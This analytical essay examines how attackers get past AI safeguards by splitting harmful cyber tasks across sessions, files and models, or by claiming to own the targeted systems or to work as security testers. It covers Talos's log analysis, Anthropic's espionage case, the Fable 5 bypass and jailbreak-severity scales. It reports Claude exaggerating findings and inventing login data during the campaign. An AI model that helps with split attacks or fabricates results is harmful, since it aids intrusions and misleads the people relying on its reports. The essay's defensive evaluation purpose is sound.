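In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' computers. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save these records of a user's requests on the machine that runs them. The attackers used models to write malware, scale up criminal operations, and search for vulnerabilities.

Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, even against attackers' simple methods. One effective method was to divide risky work across several sessions and files. Another, among the most common, was an unverified claim to own the equipment under attack. In terms of the missing-context account, splitting the work removes incriminating context, and claiming ownership adds reassuring context.

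Talos's reports that such claims succeeded and Campbell and colleagues' finding that models refused more often when a request mentioned authorisation can both be right. Campbell and colleagues measured the refusal rate over all requests, while Talos described cases in which a claim worked, often for an attacker who kept trying.

The attack toolkit Hephaestus is the example closest to split agent work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* that it used more than a dozen agents in different roles, none of which had the full objective.

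Two other cases in the logs show that a refusal rate can miss help that attackers still received. In one, an attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to a version without them, which finished the job. In the other, a model helped build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and objected only after it had supplied the basic functions. The usual method counts a task as refused if any step is refused, so this job counts as a refusal even though the operator already had a working tool.

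Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a fuller account of the espionage campaign described earlier, in which attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people approved the most important steps.

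Besides splitting up the work, the attackers posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests. It's unclear which system divided the work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues place the orchestrator outside Anthropic's service. Anthropic calls Claude the orchestration system in one passage, but says in another that the attackers' own software tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. If Claude did some of the planning, at least one session may have contained much more than a single step, and missing context would explain less of the failure.

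Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It exaggerated findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

### How often does splitting fail?

These cases can't answer this question, because investigators see only some of the attempts. Talos relies on logs that careless attackers left behind. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, and it can report only the campaigns it detects. Attackers who quickly give up after meeting refusals, or who succeed unnoticed, are unlikely to appear in either record.

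Suppose investigators find 40 jobs in which splitting got past a safeguard. That count alone doesn't show how often splitting fails, because the failure rate would be 20 percent if attackers had tried it 50 times and 99 percent if they had tried it 4,000 times.

The cases also lack a comparison with the same work requested without being split. Some of the models might have helped with that too, particularly where a claim of ownership was enough to get their help.

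Providers could publish better figures, because their records include the requests their safeguards stopped. For the accounts it bans, a provider could report how many jobs ran into a refusal or block, and how much of the work was done by then. These figures would still leave out undetected attackers, but they would include failed attempts.

Selection bias also makes it hard to say which attackers matter most. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could add. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations, questions whether an attacker's technical skill or number of techniques is a good measure of the risk they pose. Both studies rely on evidence that attackers left behind, and the most skilled attackers may leave the least evidence.

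### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The reported bypass of Fable 5 was not a split task, as far as Anthropic's description shows. But it raised a question that split tasks also raise, namely how serious it is when a safeguard lets through work that other models would do anyway. Anthropic gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
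| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The government issued its order after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users.

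In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the order, Anthropic called the finding a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. Anthropic later supported its case with the comparison described above, in which several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit.

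This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get. But it comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, and "could find" is a weak standard because it ignores how often a model succeeds. A model that finds a flaw in one try out of twenty is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time, and Anthropic did not publish success rates.

The government also had reasons to act quickly. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the think tank CNAS wrote while Fable 5 was still offline, officials received the report from a "highly credible trusted partner", and Anthropic neither fixed the problem immediately nor disabled the model. Officials could not know within three days of the release whether a minor bypass was the first sign of a larger one. They had some reason for concern, because the UK's AI Security Institute had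 developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent work within days. Anthropic also said the underlying model was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model.

How the government acted is harder to defend. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and the company received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which would have made an immediate fix difficult. A ban by nationality is also poorly suited to a bypass that an American could use equally well.

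Some observers suspected political motives. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

Anthropic responded with the classifier described earlier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Honest programmers are therefore inconvenienced to block a technique that, in Anthropic's view, gave attackers no unusual ability. The tradeoff could still be worthwhile if the classifier also stops more dangerous variants. But the 99 percent figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker divided the same work into steps.

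### Four criteria for severity

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria, and the total determines its level. They may raise that level but not lower it.

| Criterion | What it measures | Likely result for splitting as a general method |
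|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Depends on what weaker models can do alone |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | High |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High |

The last column applies the draft and is not part of it. Splitting lowered refusals in all eight of DecompBench's categories, which suggests high breadth, although not all of those categories concern cybersecurity. Li and colleagues found that automated splits worked nearly as well as manual ones, so the method takes little effort. The general idea is public, but a particular way of dividing one task would score lower on breadth and perhaps on discoverability. A grader therefore needs to specify whether the score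 is for the method or for one use of it.

The result therefore depends mostly on capability gain, and under the draft, a score of zero on this criterion ends the assessment at CJS-0. For a split task, the gain could be measured like this:

capability gain = success rate with the strong model's help − best success rate without it

In the cross-account tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the weak orchestrator solved none of the hard security exercises alone, so all of the two models' joint success counts as gain. In the older tests by Jones and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B gained little on vulnerable code from working with Claude 3 Opus. The first result would deserve a much higher score than the second, even if the strong model refused equally rarely in both.

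The comparison has to cover the whole task, because small advantages on each step compound. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a weak model completes each step 80 percent of the time while a strong model does so 98 percent of the time. If the steps succeed independently, the weak model finishes the attack about 11 percent of the time and the strong one about 82 percent. A grader who compared only single steps would see the weak model usually succeed and might conclude that the strong model adds little.

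Anthropic made this kind of single-step comparison after the Fable 5 report. That was reasonable for a report about separate vulnerabilities, but the same comparison would understate the danger of a split attack. Anthropic does allow graders to raise the level when a jailbreak combines with other known findings to create a materially greater risk. The draft is unclear about whether they can still do this after a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring.

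The draft also treats a jailbreak as a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard. If every step of a split task is something the safeguards are meant to allow, a researcher who reports the split may have a harmful result but no bypass to submit. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't apply to much of the financial crime and audit tampering in DecompBench.

People can also disagree about what counts as an existing tool. A weaker model that could do the work but refuses doesn't help the attacker, so graders should consider what help models actually give. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave prohibited help on 44 percent of 1,849 misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent, and the best two stayed below 1 percent. The most relevant baseline for attackers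 is therefore often the best open-weight model.

That baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. It assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, since every scanner detects it. The score for a split task can also rise when a developer releases a stronger model, because an old way of dividing the task may then produce results it never produced before. Testers should therefore date each severity score and repeat the assessment after major releases.

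CNAS proposed a rival set of criteria. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's: how universal a jailbreak is, the danger of the information or behaviour it unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended agent work. Adding depth would help assess agent teams, since a method that works on one question may fail over a long project.

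The industry now has a shared proposal for rating jailbreaks, but not yet an established standard. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on Anthropic's draft on 3 July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These correspond to three of the criteria in Anthropic's draft.

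### What test reports should contain

Developers are making release decisions that depend on such measurements. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed its newest model in November to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A developer that measures progress only with whole-task prompts could spend such a delay improving a safeguard that attackers avoid by dividing their work.

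A useful report would give results for whole and split versions of both harmful and legitimate tasks. These figures are invented:

| Outcome | Harmful, whole | Harmful, split | Legitimate, whole | Legitimate, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 70% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Classifier blocked | 25% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| Failed by mistake | 5% | 41% | 7% | 9% |
| Completed | 0% | 50% | 90% | 80% |

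The system stops 95 percent of harmful tasks and only 3 percent of legitimate ones when the tasks are whole. When those tasks are split across model tiers, it stops 9 percent of the harmful ones and 11 percent of the legitimate ones, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Testing only whole tasks would not reveal this failure, and the system would look excellent.

Counting model refusals separately from classifier blocks shows developers which safeguard to adjust. Most of the additional interruptions to legitimate work come from the classifier, so retraining the model to refuse less would hardly help. The developer could instead let the classifier read the user's original request along with the brief. Requests that a weaker model answered after a block need their own row in the results, or they will look like ordinary completions. Another 41 percent of harmful tasks failed because the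 model made mistakes, and the next model may complete more of them if it makes fewer.

The report should also give the success rate of a weaker model working alone. If the tested system completes 50 percent of the harmful split tasks and the weaker model completes 45 percent alone, the system adds only 5 percentage points, compared with 50 if the weaker model completes none.

Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the request separately from the answer, and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Tasks split across models need a third score for the finished result, because each request and answer may look harmless, and only someone who examines the combined work can tell whether the attacker got what they wanted. They already ask security experts to judge what a coding agent has built, and the same experts could judge what several models produce together.

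Results for each model are still necessary because they help identify which one failed, but they can't be added up to predict what a team of models will do. For example, Gray Swan's public tracker publishes one report per model, and its misuse benchmarks give the chance of a break within one attempt. That format doesn't cover a job that passes through three models in thirty requests. Someone also has to test the whole team, with its orchestrator, classifiers and fallbacks in place.

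A test of the whole system should also include monitoring. Testers who counted only refusals would have scored the espionage campaign as a complete failure of Anthropic's safeguards, although the company eventually detected it and banned the accounts. Testers could report how much of a task an attacker finishes before detection, and how long detection takes. Detection time matters partly because records are eventually deleted. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If an attacker spread a task over several months, the early records might be gone before the task was finished, unless a stateful monitor kept its own.

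The setup needs as much detail as the results. At a minimum, a reader needs to know:

- who divided the task, and whether the tested models ever received the original request
- whether each step began with an empty history
- how many attempts the testers made
- what access the account had.

The last item has become more important as providers offer more kinds of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for approved security professionals, while its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work. A refusal rate measured on an ordinary account could be far higher than a verified team would see, and one measured on a verified account would make the public product look more permissive than it is.

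Testers can do this without publishing the steps they used. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, mainly to stop developers from training on them. Testers who study splitting could do the same and release only the rates.

A poor result on split tasks shouldn't automatically stop a release. Splitting tasks sharply reduced refusals for all seven agents in DecompBench, so a rule against any such weakness would block all seven. Anthropic has given a similar warning about narrow jailbreaks. A large capability gain in a dangerous field is a much better reason for delay, especially if monitoring would detect an attack too late to prevent harm.

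Someone other than the developer should check that judgement. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could run tests that split work across models before release. Teams that combine models from several companies are harder to cover because no single developer is responsible for them. CNAS wants a standing government process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry, and that process could also test these mixed teams.

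Outside researchers can help if companies let them share what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Without that sharing, two providers targeted by a split attack would each learn only about their own half. But the programme covers only cybersecurity, and most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.
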